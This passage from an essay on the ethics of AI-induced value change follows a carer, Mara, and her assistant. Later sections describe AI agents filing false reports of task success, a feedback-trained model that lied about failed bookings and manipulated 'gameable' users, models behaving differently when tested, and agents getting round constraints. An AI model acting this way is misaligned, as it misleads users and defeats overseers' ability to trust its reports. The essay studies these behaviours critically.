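The comparison will fail if the influence reaches everyone, as Ritter's example of the telescope suggests it might. People on the waiting list receive polished messages from other families and may start to write in the same way. The developer can look for this by comparing the waiting list's answers with those the same people gave at the start of the year, although an economic crisis or a television series about dementia could also have changed their answers. Releasing the tool a year earlier in some randomly chosen towns would give a better comparison, since most people a family deals with day to day would then have the same access to the tool as the family does.

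At the end of the year, the developer could ask some carers to write without the tool for a month. If they start mentioning quarrels again within a week or two, the omissions mostly depended on the tool's drafts. If Mara writes her own update after another bad visit, leaves out the accusation and the shouting, and calls the message candid, the change no longer depends on the tool.

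## Judging which value changes are acceptable

A change that no longer depends on the tool may be damage the tool has done or something Mara has learned. The change in her sense of duty could be either. She now thinks she owes her father good care rather than her own time, expects less of herself, and is content with that. If the developer's study has shown that the assistant caused part of this change, has the assistant wronged her?

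### An explanation is not a verdict

Knowing what caused a value change does not settle whether the change is acceptable. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) illustrates this with the birth control pill, which many people credit with changing sexual morality in the Netherlands. Dutch doctors had been reluctant to prescribe earlier contraceptives, which often failed, because they did not want to contribute to abortions. The pill's reliability removed that objection. Women could also take it for medical reasons, without planning to have sex, so it was less taboo than the condom. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women used it. Many people's private views had begun to shift before the pill arrived. Someone can accept this explanation and still welcome the change, regret it or think it morally neutral.

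Van de Poel allows a fourth verdict, uncertainty, for cases where people lack the experience to judge. This is common with new technology. It may apply to Mara, because hardly anyone has yet cared for an ageing parent with an assistant's help from the first symptoms until the parent's death, and then looked back on it.

Mara's contentment doesn't show that the change is acceptable either. Some philosophers identify values with second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette may also wish he didn't, and he could fairly resent whoever got him started. Mara has no such conflict, because she is glad to feel less guilty. But an influence that changes what she wants can also change what she wants to want, just as Bob approved of himself once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

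Van de Poel finds it more promising to treat values as beliefs about what is good. New information or experience can justify changing a belief, so it could also justify changing a value. If Mara found that her father eats better when a carer cooks, and that her visits ended in shouting whenever she came straight from work, she would have reason to rethink how she looks after him. But if she has only had a year of replies that treated her time as something to protect from him, she has learned nothing new about either of them. If the assistant summarised the carer's notes and left out that her father asks for her every Wednesday, then by this standard it wronged her, even if she is content, because it withheld a fact that bears on her belief.

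The standard helps less where people agree on the facts. Mara can observe whether her father eats, but not whether a daughter who arranges good meals has done her duty.

### Whether she could have changed course

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, judges a value change by how it came about rather than by whether the new value is better. In the essay sequence *The Value Change Problem* and the 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate change. The term "legitimate" comes from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, whatever one thinks of its policies.

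Ammann gives examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Both end up with the same value, so the value itself cannot explain why most people object only to what happened to Elsa. In Ammann's view, the difference is how much each of them determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it.

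A third case is closer to Mara's. A recommender system fills Finley's feed with jazz videos, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley had not been curious about jazz before, and the company's commercial interests shaped the feed. Ammann considers this change neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

Mara had more control than Finley in one respect. In October she ignored the suggestion of a paid carer, and she could have kept ignoring it. But she never set out to rethink what she owed her father, and a person can redirect only a change she has noticed. In the autocomplete experiments, most participants denied that the suggestions had influenced them. By Ammann's standard, then, the change in Mara's views over the year is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable. It would have come closer to meeting the standard if, for instance, the assistant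 had shown Mara in the spring what she wrote in January about her visits and asked whether she still saw it that way.

The second half of Ammann's claim implies that an assistant could also wrong Mara without altering any of her values. A developer might try to stay safe by having the assistant hold her to her January values, with a reminder whenever she missed a visit, but this would wrong her if she had good reasons to change her mind. Ammann gives several arguments for counting such obstruction as a harm. One is that people who cannot revise their values do not determine the shape of their own lives. Another, from John Stuart Mill, is that people have so often been wrong about what is valuable that they should keep room to change their minds.

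One objection is that self-determination cannot be the whole of legitimacy, since parents form their children's values long before the children can steer the process, and bereavement changes people who never chose it. Ammann offers the account as a starting point and proposes to test it against parenting and education. Ammann also accepts that it rules out some good changes. For example, pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful would be illegitimate, because nobody would have taken part in changing their own values.

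The account also protects only the person whose values change. Mara could rethink her duty with full awareness, reflecting at every step, and still end up neglecting her father.

### Whether the new value solves the problem

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) builds its pragmatist standard on the work of the American philosopher John Dewey. For Dewey, the fact that someone desires a thing "only raises the question of its desirability". The paper defines values as "evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experiences" and are shared to some extent within a society. On this view, a value is a tool, and people can find that it no longer works.

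Dewey called the process by which they find out "inquiry". It starts with an indeterminate situation, in which something feels wrong but nobody has yet said what. People use their existing values to identify a problem, then try a solution. If it fails, they try another. The outcome tests the values as well as the solution, because both came from earlier situations and may not suit the new one.

Inquiry can change values in three ways. In value dynamism, people reinterpret a value for one situation without changing the general idea. Van de Poel and Kudina count the Google Glass debate as value dynamism because the new worries about cameras at dinner did not change what most people mean by privacy. In value adaptation, the new interpretation carries over to other situations. Van de Poel (2022), in his summary of *Understanding technology-induced value change*, gives the example of the "right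 to be forgotten". The early internet favoured remembering everything, until people began to suffer for it. One teacher, for example, lost a job over an old Facebook photo that showed bottles of alcohol. Court cases against Google around 2014 made the new interpretation general. In value emergence, a new value appears, such as sustainability.

Mara's old idea of duty had stopped working. She could not keep her job, visit her father as often as she thought she should and also stay patient when he accused her of theft. If the new arrangement leaves him safe and in reasonable spirits, and she can visit without shouting at him, the change in her idea of duty has resolved the situation and the assistant has helped. That is not the case if he sits alone most afternoons and she has merely stopped mentioning the problem in her messages. Dewey held that successful inquiry transforms the situation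 itself, so Mara's peace of mind is not enough, and an investigator would have to go and see how her father is.

That is an advantage over asking her, but it only partly removes the original difficulty. Van de Poel's summary lists five functions of values, including discovering what matters morally in a situation and judging whether a problem has been resolved. If Mara's idea of duty has narrowed to safety and meals, that change will keep her both from seeing her father's loneliness as a problem and from counting it against her solution.

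A pragmatist can reply that people do not rely on values alone. Dewey also recognised an immediate valuing that comes before reflection and can conflict with a person's general ideas. If Mara's father weeps when she leaves, she may feel that something is wrong before she has any principle that explains why, and that feeling can start a new inquiry. This reply works only if she learns of such moments. An assistant that changes the carer's note from "very upset this afternoon" to "a quieter day" would make it harder for her to find out whether her new idea of duty is good.

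### Whether the new value is wiser than the old one

Developers usually record people's preferences, which don't include reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that this prevents anyone from telling whether a change in values is progress or drift. If a man ranks his career above his friends, the ranking looks the same whether he is ambitious or his family has pressured him. In a record of preferences, even the rejection of slavery looks like a change of taste. Written principles have reasons behind them, but their wording doesn't determine how they apply. A model told to "be helpful" to a student with a take-home exam might supply the answers, refuse, or explain the concepts, and could justify any of these as helpful.

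Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and the institutions around them to use "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which restricts how people can form sentences but not what they talk about. Their best-developed example is moral graph elicitation, a procedure designed by Oliver Klingefjord and others. It treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, if it matters to them as more than a means to an end.

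A language model first interviews participants about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first said that ChatGPT should cite the Bible and tell her not to have one, but after reflecting found that they cared whether she could consult trusted, more experienced mentors. Participants then judge whether someone in that situation would become wiser by following one value rather than another. An algorithm uses a graph of these judgements to identify the values that the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

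Edelman and colleagues draw on philosophers' accounts of what makes one value an improvement on another. The new value may correct an error or omission in the old one, or it may be more comprehensive than two conflicting values and explain when each should take priority. For example, respect for the person one is talking to can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

An interviewer using this method might find that in January Mara paid attention to whether her father had the company of someone who loves him, and in December to whether he was safe, clean and fed. The December value takes account of what she can sustain and what a trained carer does better, which the January value left out, but it leaves out loving company. A wiser value than either might be to notice which parts of his care only a daughter can give. If Mara recognises this as what she meant all along, the assistant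 has helped to lead her away from something she still cares about, and she has grounds for complaint. If she thinks it over and stands by her December view, then by this standard she has none.

The difficulty is that Mara reflects with the values she holds in December, and the language model that interviews her may persuade her, just as some users of the chatbot Day were persuaded by a model's account of their values. The people who judge which values are wiser may also have used assistants for years. The 89% figure shows that people accept the procedure as fair, but not that it picks out wiser values. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation as an open question, so they do not claim to have settled cases like Mara's.

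A developer could reduce the problem by instead asking people whose parents have already died to judge the two ideas of duty, without telling them which came first. They know how such decisions look afterwards, and many of them cared for their parents before assistants existed.

### When people come to fit the machine

Mara's December idea of duty is much easier for an assistant to serve than her earlier one, and none of these standards covers that difference. An assistant can find a carer and write the instructions, but it cannot sit with her father on a Wednesday afternoon.

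*The message hidden within the pattern* (2026), a paper in the journal AI and Society, names this the reverse alignment problem. Its argument is that alignment works in two directions. Developers can fit machines to the full complexity of human values, which is notoriously hard. Alternatively, people can reduce and simplify their values, preferences and goals until machines can satisfy them more easily, and the paper holds that this is already happening. (The organisation RadicalxChange has given the term a different meaning: its event *Reverse Alignment* (2026) concerned preparing institutions, economies and democracies for AI.)

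The mechanism is what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Designers reduce a value with many dimensions to a simple proxy that a system can measure and maximise. People in society then often adopt the proxy without noticing. The match between people and machine improves because people have become more "machine-like". The resulting alignment may be undesirable, and may even conflict with the social values that the designers set out to serve.

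Ammann uses Nguyen's work to explain how a system can also block later correction. Once a school measures education by grades, students and teachers notice less of what grades miss, such as curiosity, so they are less likely to discover that grades are a poor measure. Similarly, an AI that screens job applications by a firm's existing criteria will pass over the unusual candidate who might have taught a human reader to look for something else.

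A value can become simpler without becoming worse. For example, a person with diabetes who starts aiming for a blood-sugar target has simplified her idea of health, and may live longer as a result. So the shift in Mara's values towards what the product can do is only a reason to investigate. The reason is stronger if many users' ideas of friendship, study and family duty all shift towards the parts an assistant can handle, and seldom the other way, because it is then hard to believe that each person has separately learned something.

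A fairly simple check is to ask Mara herself what her father has lost under the new arrangement. If she can name a loss and still prefers the arrangement, she has made a choice. If she cannot think of any, she may have missed the loss because of the simpler value.

### Whether mediation theory can condemn anything

All these standards require that someone can step back far enough to judge. Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, denies that anyone can step outside technology to do so, because the frameworks people use to criticise technology are themselves mediated by it. He compares being against technology to being against gravity or language, since all three are conditions of human life. He takes his alternative from Michel Foucault, who described critique as a "limit attitude" in which one examines what seems universal and necessary and asks which parts of it are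 arbitrary and could be different.

On this view, Mara's January values have no special authority. Technology had also shaped her belief that she owed her father her own time, since the car let her live an hour away and still visit twice a week. Her task is to understand how the assistant, like the car, has changed her idea of duty, and then to shape her life with the assistant knowingly. Designers have a matching task, because Verbeek holds that it is immoral to refuse responsibility for a technology's influence on people. He holds that designing a technology to influence people is not immoral in itself, since every design influences them.

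He asks designers to assess the effects they intend, the effects they could have foreseen, the form of the influence, and the eventual outcomes. To assess the form, he uses a scheme by the design researcher Nynke Tromp and her colleagues, who sort influences by strength and visibility.

| | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Coercive: a speed bump | Decisive: a building of several storeys without a lift |
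| Weak | Persuasive: a beep that reminds a driver to wear a seat belt | Seductive: a coffee machine in a hall, which gets colleagues talking |

The finished draft is a seductive influence because Mara can easily delete it but does not see it as an influence. Verbeek does not reject all hidden influence. He thinks many people would object less to a road design that slows drivers down without their noticing than to scents that make shoppers buy more than they intended. An assistant that makes it easy to do less for one's father lies somewhere between the two.

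Verbeek's main example is a telecare system that monitors the activity of people with a chronic lung disease and advises them on exercise. It gives patients more control, but it makes them more responsible when things go wrong and could make illness the centre of their lives. He suggests that designers might respond by limiting patients to two checks a day and requiring regular visits to a nurse or doctor. The developer of Mara's assistant could similarly have it suggest a phone call after every few written updates.

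According to Verbeek, the developer wronged Mara if it ignored effects it could have foreseen. He does not say whether expecting less of herself is a bad outcome, and critics regard this as the central weakness of mediation theory. If technology helps form the standards by which people judge it, the theory can describe how those standards changed but seems to give no grounds for condemning the change. Verbeek insists that some relations between people and technologies are better than others. His four steps require arguments for and against each effect, but they don't establish which arguments are good.

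*Beyond the means?* (2025), an article from Radboud University, traces the weakness to the school's break with Heidegger. Heidegger held that modern technology has an essence, a way of revealing the world in which everything appears as a stock of resources. Ihde and Verbeek set this idea aside to study particular technologies. The article argues that this undermined their own normative aims, which still require Heidegger's idea. It also argues that their theory of mediation, which they present as an alternative to the view of technology as a neutral instrument, helps keep that view appealing.

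The article identifies a real gap in mediation theory, but the remedy it points to, Heidegger's idea, is too general to fill it. Mara's critics could use the idea to object that her father has become a set of care tasks to schedule, but the same objection applies to the agency's rota and his pill box, which nobody wants to abolish. A criticism of modern technology as a whole does not help a developer choose between two versions of an assistant.

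Verbeek replies that giving up an external position does not mean giving up all critical distance. Logically, he is right, because a standard's origin does not determine whether it is sound, and people often criticise their own language in that language. Mara can compare her January view with her December one, or her father's with both. But when these views conflict, mediation theory provides no way to decide which should prevail. Like VSD, it needs a separate moral theory for that.

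### The charge of a political deficit

A related objection is that postphenomenologists overlook power because they focus on individual users, a focus Ritter also criticised. Longo and Kudina attribute this objection to several critics, including David Kaplan, who warned that the school risks being "naïve to power" if it ignores political economy and history. Describing Mara's messages would not lead a researcher to ask why one daughter does most of this work unpaid, or who profits when she relies on a subscription to cope with it.

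Verbeek's reply, which he calls political postphenomenology, again draws on Foucault. He treats power as part of mediation rather than an outside force acting on it. Mara's drafts give her control over what the family knows about her father, and an analyst can study that control in the messages.

In their study of people who ask ChatGPT to describe them, Longo and Kudina instead draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt. For Arendt, people judge politically when they consider how a thing appears to others from other positions. Longo and Kudina conclude that critics who search for an algorithm's politics inside its code are looking in the wrong place. They compare these critics to a visitor in a story by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle who sees Oxford's colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university.

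One blogger in their study found that ChatGPT's portrait "sounded like me without being about me". On Reddit, people who compared their portraits noticed how alike they were, and one wondered whether "we're all the same person". A single user could hardly have discovered this. If carers compared the updates their assistants had written, they might find that everyone's father was "a little confused" and "eating better". This would give them good reason to criticise the assistant without seeing its code or stepping outside technology.

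This answers the charge of individualism well, but it does less to answer the complaint that the theory cannot condemn a value change. Carers in a forum could notice that their messages are all alike, or they could agree that a good daughter sends calm ones. Comparing portraits also gives no one control over how a company trains its model. Longo and Kudina recommend that designers build in "productive friction", so that people can revise and contest what a system produces, and that policymakers assess how AI makes people visible to others as well as auditing models and data. These measures help people judge value changes, but people must still decide which ones are acceptable.

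### Who should decide

The standards differ in what someone has to know to apply them, and therefore in who can.

| What someone has to find out | Where the standard comes from | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant withhold or distort facts that Mara needed? | Van de Poel on justified beliefs | The developer |
| Could she notice the change, and slow or reverse it? | Ammann; Verbeek on hidden influence | The developer |
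| Do users' values drift towards what the product can do? | The reverse alignment problem | Outside researchers with the developer's data |
| Has the change solved the problem it arose from? | Van de Poel and Kudina | Mara, her father, her siblings and his carers |
| Is the new idea of duty wiser than the old one? | Edelman and colleagues | Mara for her own life; the public for rules that affect everyone |

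A developer can apply the first two standards without taking a view on what children owe their parents, because both concern the developer's own conduct. It can check a sample of summaries against the carers' notes and test whether users know what their stored profile contains. Verbeek would add that letting users switch the feature off is not enough. He criticises the idea of the opt-out because it assumes a user whom the technology has not shaped, and by December Mara may see no reason to switch anything off.

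The last standard is whether whoever changes people's values has a mandate to do so. Kanwal and Tran point out that societies often shape preferences on purpose. Schools teach fairness and tolerance, and health services try to make people want to stop smoking. In a democracy, voters can remove the officials responsible for these programmes, and parents can argue with the school. Nobody has given a software company a comparable mandate over family duty. If assistants led millions of people to expect less of themselves towards ageing parents, the burden would fall on public services and on old people who live alone, most of whom would have had no say.

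A public decision could regulate companies without telling Mara how often to visit. It could settle, for instance, whether an assistant may suggest paid care in place of a family visit when nobody has asked, or whether a company may train on ratings of such suggestions. A citizens' assembly that includes carers and old people could consider these questions, and a legislature could act on them.

Edelman and colleagues worry that such bodies are too slow for AI, and propose AI representatives that would apply a public's recorded values to new cases in real time. That might work for negotiating over a building project, but it is a poor way to decide how far AI may influence people's values, because the representative would be an AI system interpreting values that other AI systems had helped to form. A slow decision is safer here, and in the meantime the developer can keep to the standards that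 govern its conduct.

By those standards, Mara has a complaint against the assistant. Its drafts softened or left out the bad days, so she had to judge what her father needed from a record that lacked much of the evidence. She could object to that and still think that booking the Wednesday carer was right. The fact that she now visits less does not by itself mean the assistant wronged her, since that may be the best a tired woman with a job can do.

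## Applying the tools to AI agents that pursue goals

One Tuesday evening in the second year, Mara's father falls. He is unhurt, but the carer reports the fall, and the agent starts looking for someone to sit with him on Wednesday night. His usual agency has nobody free. The agent writes to two other agencies, sends one of them a summary of his medical history, moves Mara's dentist appointment, and tells her brother that everything is under control. The agent takes about sixty steps before Mara wakes up, and on Sunday she will read four lines about them.

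### A night with no user in it

Mediation theory describes how a technology relates a person to the world, but no one was using the agent on Tuesday night. Ihde's background relation comes closest, but it describes technologies like central heating, which don't send messages in someone's name as the agent did when it wrote to Mara's brother. The analyst can still describe what people perceived afterwards. Her brother read a message, a clerk at the agency read a medical summary, and Mara will read a report. But the agent's choice of which parts of her father's history to send fits none of Ihde's relations, because nobody was perceiving or acting through it at the time.

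The Sunday report is the weak point. Mara reads it as she would read a thermometer, to find out about something else, but unlike a thermometer reading, the report can be influenced by what its reader hopes to see. The agent writes it, and the developer may have trained the agent on how much people liked earlier reports.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) formally defines the danger of "agentic upward deception." A user sets a goal *g*, the agent carries out a series of actions τ, and the user sees only the agent's final report R. An evaluator can apply an evaluation function Φ to either the actions or the report, and it returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The deception occurs, with or without malice, when the report makes a failed task look successful, so that Φ(g, R) = 1 although Φ(g, τ) = 0.

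*AgentDecept* (2026) describes several cases in which agents gave false or misleading reports of their work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to clean up a Gmail account, used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. GLM 5.3 FlashX ran into login errors while returning an Amazon purchase and made up a return number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions a user wanted in Spotify but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and mentioned only the additions. These cases were selected from a benchmark that puts agents under pressure, so they do not show how often an ordinary user would receive such a report.

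Training can make agents produce such reports almost every time. Raters seldom inspect an agent's whole history, so the agent may raise its score through actions they cannot see, without being penalized. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) found that further training for task success raised the rate of deception to nearly 100% in its three test environments. A training method designed around what the evaluator cannot see brought the rate close to zero. The deception therefore depends heavily on the evaluation method, which developers can change.

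A mediation theorist can correctly reply that Mara is still a user, since she chose the goal and lives with the results. Verbeek's questions about what a technology brings out and what it hides also work well on the Sunday report. But the analyst needs the record of the agent's actions to answer them, because Mara has no experience of the steps the report leaves out.

### What separates a planner from a speed bump

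Script analysts would describe the agent by what Latour calls its program of action. *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts* (Arzroomchilar and Novotný, 2018) explains how Latour applies this idea to a murder. The man's program is revenge, the gun's is to shoot, and together they produce a killing that was part of neither program.

Described this way, a speed bump has a program of action (cars slow down), and so does Mara's agent (her father stays safe at home). Ihde's "technological intentionality" also covers both, since it does not imply goals. Neither term distinguishes systems that pursue goals from those that don't, which is the difference that matters most to someone about to leave a system unattended.

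Latour's story of the hotel keys illustrates that difference. When guests ignored the sign, the manager had to think of attaching a weight to each key, because a sign can't devise a new method. Mara's agent can write the sign and, if nobody obeys it, come up with the weight itself.

Philosophers disagree about whether this makes a machine an agent in the full sense. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) summarises the standard view, on which an agent acts intentionally, and notes that many philosophers tie intentions to mental states such as beliefs and desires. Others prefer criteria that an observer can check. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Leonard Dung describes an "agency profile", in which a system can have more or less goal-directedness, autonomy,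 efficacy, planning and ability to act for reasons. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) also favours observable criteria, and divides AI agency into a computational dimension, a social one (how far the system changes relationships around it) and a legal one (whether it could have rights and duties).

Without settling that dispute, a developer can test whether a system is pursuing a result by blocking one route to it and seeing whether the system finds another. The psychologist William James described the idea in 1890. He contrasted iron filings, which press against a card placed between them and a magnet, with Romeo, who climbs the wall that separates him from Juliet.

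| System | Usual route to the result | What blocks it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bump | It jolts cars that go too fast. | Drivers go round it on the verge. | Nothing, until an engineer adds a post. |
| Thermostat | It switches on the boiler. | The fuel runs out. | It keeps calling for heat from the boiler. |
| Satellite navigation | It plots the fastest road. | The road closes. | It finds another road, but it can only ever choose roads. |
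| Mara's agent | It books the usual agency. | The agency has nobody free. | It might try another agency, ask a neighbour, or tell Mara that her father does not need anyone. |

The result varies by degree, depending on how many kinds of route a system can find and whether anyone listed them for it in advance.

Suppose the developer suspects that the agent leaves quarrels out of its messages to keep the family on good terms. The developer could add a check that rejects any message omitting a conflict recorded in the agent's notes. If the agent then reports the quarrels plainly, leaving them out was probably a habit of drafting. But the agent might start putting them in an attachment, or write to the brother less often after a bad week. It might also stop recording conflicts in its notes. That would be the most worrying response, because the check relies on those notes. The developer should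 also run the same situations, for comparison, with a brother who has asked to hear about every quarrel and is never upset by them. If the agent still omits them, it is probably not doing so to keep the peace.

A system can also pursue a result but lack the ability to find a second route, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that it isn't pursuing the result. Users often want an agent to find another route, such as trying the next agency when the usual one is full. The worry is that an agent will treat a limit someone set on purpose, such as "do not share his diagnosis", as one more obstacle. Ranisch and Salloch mention agents that rewrote code to get past constraints on their task.

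### Strategies that nobody inscribed

Training can produce traits that nobody chose, such as excessive warmth, and also strategies for getting a result. The clearest demonstration is an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which investigated what happens when a developer trains a language model on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

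The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, on conversations with simulated users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, in which users described a personal problem such as gambling, wanted to make a booking, wondered whether to try something risky, or raised a political question. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained Llama on both, and began the next round with the new version.

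Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error, and it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, telling it explicitly that hiding an error counted as deception. The model being trained stopped learning to lie about bookings. Instead, when it could not make a booking, it learned to talk users out of wanting one, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

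This is close to a blocked-route test, although the researchers did not design it as one. The new route emerged from repeated training, however, and a model whose training had ended might not have found one. The error message also contained an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made this strategy easier to learn.

A script analyst could say that people wrote part of this script, because the researchers had created users who punished bad news. But nobody had written the remark about the weather, and the filter was meant to stop dishonesty. Reading the training data might not have revealed the problem either. In the conversations about personal problems, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, yet the model still learned to give harmful replies. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, a shorter account of the experiment,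 offers a possible explanation. When slightly worse replies consistently score higher than slightly better ones, a model may learn to give replies worse than any in the examples. If so, an analyst could read every example without finding anything objectionable.

The model also learned to treat users differently. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful replies can win their approval. When only 2% of the users with personal problems were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In another version, half the users were gameable. The only other difference between the two groups was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model used the colour to tell them apart. When all users' opening messages were identical, the model had to judge from the conversation, and it behaved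 harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

De-scription based on an agent's average behaviour would miss a script that applies to one user in fifty. A stored note that Mara is "often tired, dislikes conflict" is the kind of cue that an agent could learn to exploit during training.

The experiment was limited by its simulated users, conversations of one or two turns, and some artificial situations, as the researchers acknowledge. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They do not claim that the models made lasting changes to anyone's values. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploits weaknesses in how people give feedback.

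Later work supports the concern but makes the remedy less straightforward. In 2024, mixing safety examples into the training had helped little, even when they made up 75% of the data. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports that safety training can make such behaviour better or worse, depending on the design of the environment. A developer therefore cannot assume that a safeguard that worked in one product will work in the next.

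*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a team improved chat models in production, concludes that predictions of users' thumbs-up are unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the final answer, so the predictor favoured long replies over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes, so it favoured flattery. The team kept the predictions only as an additional score for choosing among candidate replies. Nobody on the team had wanted a model that avoids asking questions. In Mara's case, such a model might not ask what her brother needs to know.

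### When watching changes the behaviour

Recent models often recognise when someone is testing them, so an agent's good conduct in a test is weaker evidence of how it behaves when no one is testing it. Akrich could assume that the lamp, like a speed bump, stayed the same whether or not anyone was studying it. Analysts who read transcripts or interview users make a similar assumption about the assistant.

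A test can also miss harmful behaviour that the model does nothing to hide. Williams and colleagues ran standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language on their trained models. Many scored about the same as before training, and models trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference, presumably because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues that marked a gameable user. Adding safety data improved some scores, but the harmful behaviour largely remained.

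Ethnographers have long dealt with people who behave better when observed. A household may look after its lamp more carefully while a visitor is in the room, so a researcher stays for weeks until people get used to her. This does not work on an AI agent that keeps no memory between tests, because it cannot get used to the researcher.

Asking a model for its reasons is less reliable than asking a designer. Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning before replying, and found that it nearly always justified whatever training had rewarded. One model had read that thousands of doctors were certain a user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine. It still recommended the drug, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The reasoning may not show how the model arrived at its reply, so an analyst should treat it as behaviour that also needs explaining.

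### Verbeek's answer and a critic's

Verbeek would attribute moral agency to the person and the technology together rather than to either alone. In his account, as Arzroomchilar and Novotný explain it, moral agency requires intentionality and freedom, and both belong to the combination. When someone admires a view through binoculars, the binoculars help to form the experience. Energy-saving bulbs led people to light gardens they had previously left dark, so energy use rose. Verbeek takes such unplanned effects as a reason not to regard artefacts as simply unfree, and he adds that no human being is wholly free either.

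Arzroomchilar and Novotný object that the person does the looking and binoculars only provide a frame. They argue that, by Verbeek's reasoning, branches that make a walker in a forest change direction would also share in moral agency. They add that he has no way to distinguish a knife from a self-driving car that has to respond to unforeseen traffic. Verbeek wrote in 2014 that people misread him if they think he attributes human-like agency to technologies. Arzroomchilar and Novotný reply that his theory gives him no way to make that distinction.

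Verbeek's view helps explain Tuesday night's message that everything was under control. It came from an agent trained to please and a woman who had asked it to keep the family on good terms, and neither would have sent it alone. But a developer deciding whether to let the agent write to strangers needs to know which of the two will try another approach after being refused.

The critics, Arzroomchilar and Novotný, conclude that artefacts are powerful tools and no more, and they describe light bulbs as "just what we make them to be". That is true of light bulbs, but it does not fit the model that Williams and colleagues were trying to stop from deceiving people. Elsewhere in the article, Arzroomchilar and Novotný arrange artefacts on a spectrum of intelligent behaviour and allow that a robot might one day be a full moral agent. This spectrum suits Mara's agent better than their conclusion does,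 and blocked-route tests could help place a system on it.

### Who is responsible, and what will it do next?

Latour's idea of delegation suggests another answer, that the agent's judgement is borrowed. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) objects to AI developers' published safety frameworks, and to the laws built on them, because they treat a model as the sole author of its failures. Singhal traces the model's judgement, which he calls "a conscience on loan", to four main human sources: the data people produced, their rankings of the model's outputs, its written constitution, and the thresholds at which the developer must add safeguards. On this view, a model that is said to have gone rogue has crossed a line that people drew without foreseeing the situation it was in.

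Suppose the medical summary sent on Tuesday night mentioned that Mara's father is incontinent, which the new agency did not need to know. An incident report might record that the agent disclosed private information. Singhal wants such reports to identify who made the relevant decisions, as well as what the model did. Perhaps raters had preferred thorough handovers, and a manager had decided to let the agent email new recipients without asking. Singhal would hold people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene.

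This claim about responsibility may well be right, but it does not help anyone predict what the agent will do next. A complete list of the people whose judgement went into the agent would not show how it responds when an agency turns it down. Singhal accepts that training transforms the judgements it takes in and sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated. Singhal also leaves how well existing safeguards work as an open empirical question.

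The two questions are easy to confuse because Singhal describes rogueness as the distance between a model's behaviour and a line people drew, rather than as a property of the model itself. That description fits the word "rogue", since one company may forbid what another allows. But how readily an agent gets round a restriction is a property of the agent in its setting, and a developer can measure it.

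Singhal usefully predicts that a badly worded instruction to raters can simultaneously affect every family that uses the agent, because every copy of a model shares the same flaws. In most institutions, by contrast, several people check an important decision, so others can catch one person's mistake.

### Agents in the clinic

Ranisch and Salloch ask how agentic AI in medicine could change morality. By "agentic AI" they mean networks of agents that divide up a task, such as diagnosing a patient and arranging the treatment. They use the three domains Danaher and Sætra proposed: decisions, relationships and perception.

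If these networks become better at diagnosis than doctors, a doctor who does not use one may come to seem negligent. Supervising them may be like supervising a team of junior colleagues, which takes more attention than checking a single tool. The patient-doctor relationship could become "polyadic", involving several agents that also interact with each other, with one coordinating the rest. Patients used to an agent's constant availability and confident tone may expect the same from doctors and become less tolerant of doctors who admit uncertainty.

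This approach works better than Ihde's diagrams when the user is absent, because it starts with everyone involved in a practice. Applied to Mara's family, it suggests that relatives may come to expect a carer within the hour and think badly of a daughter who takes a day to find one by phone.

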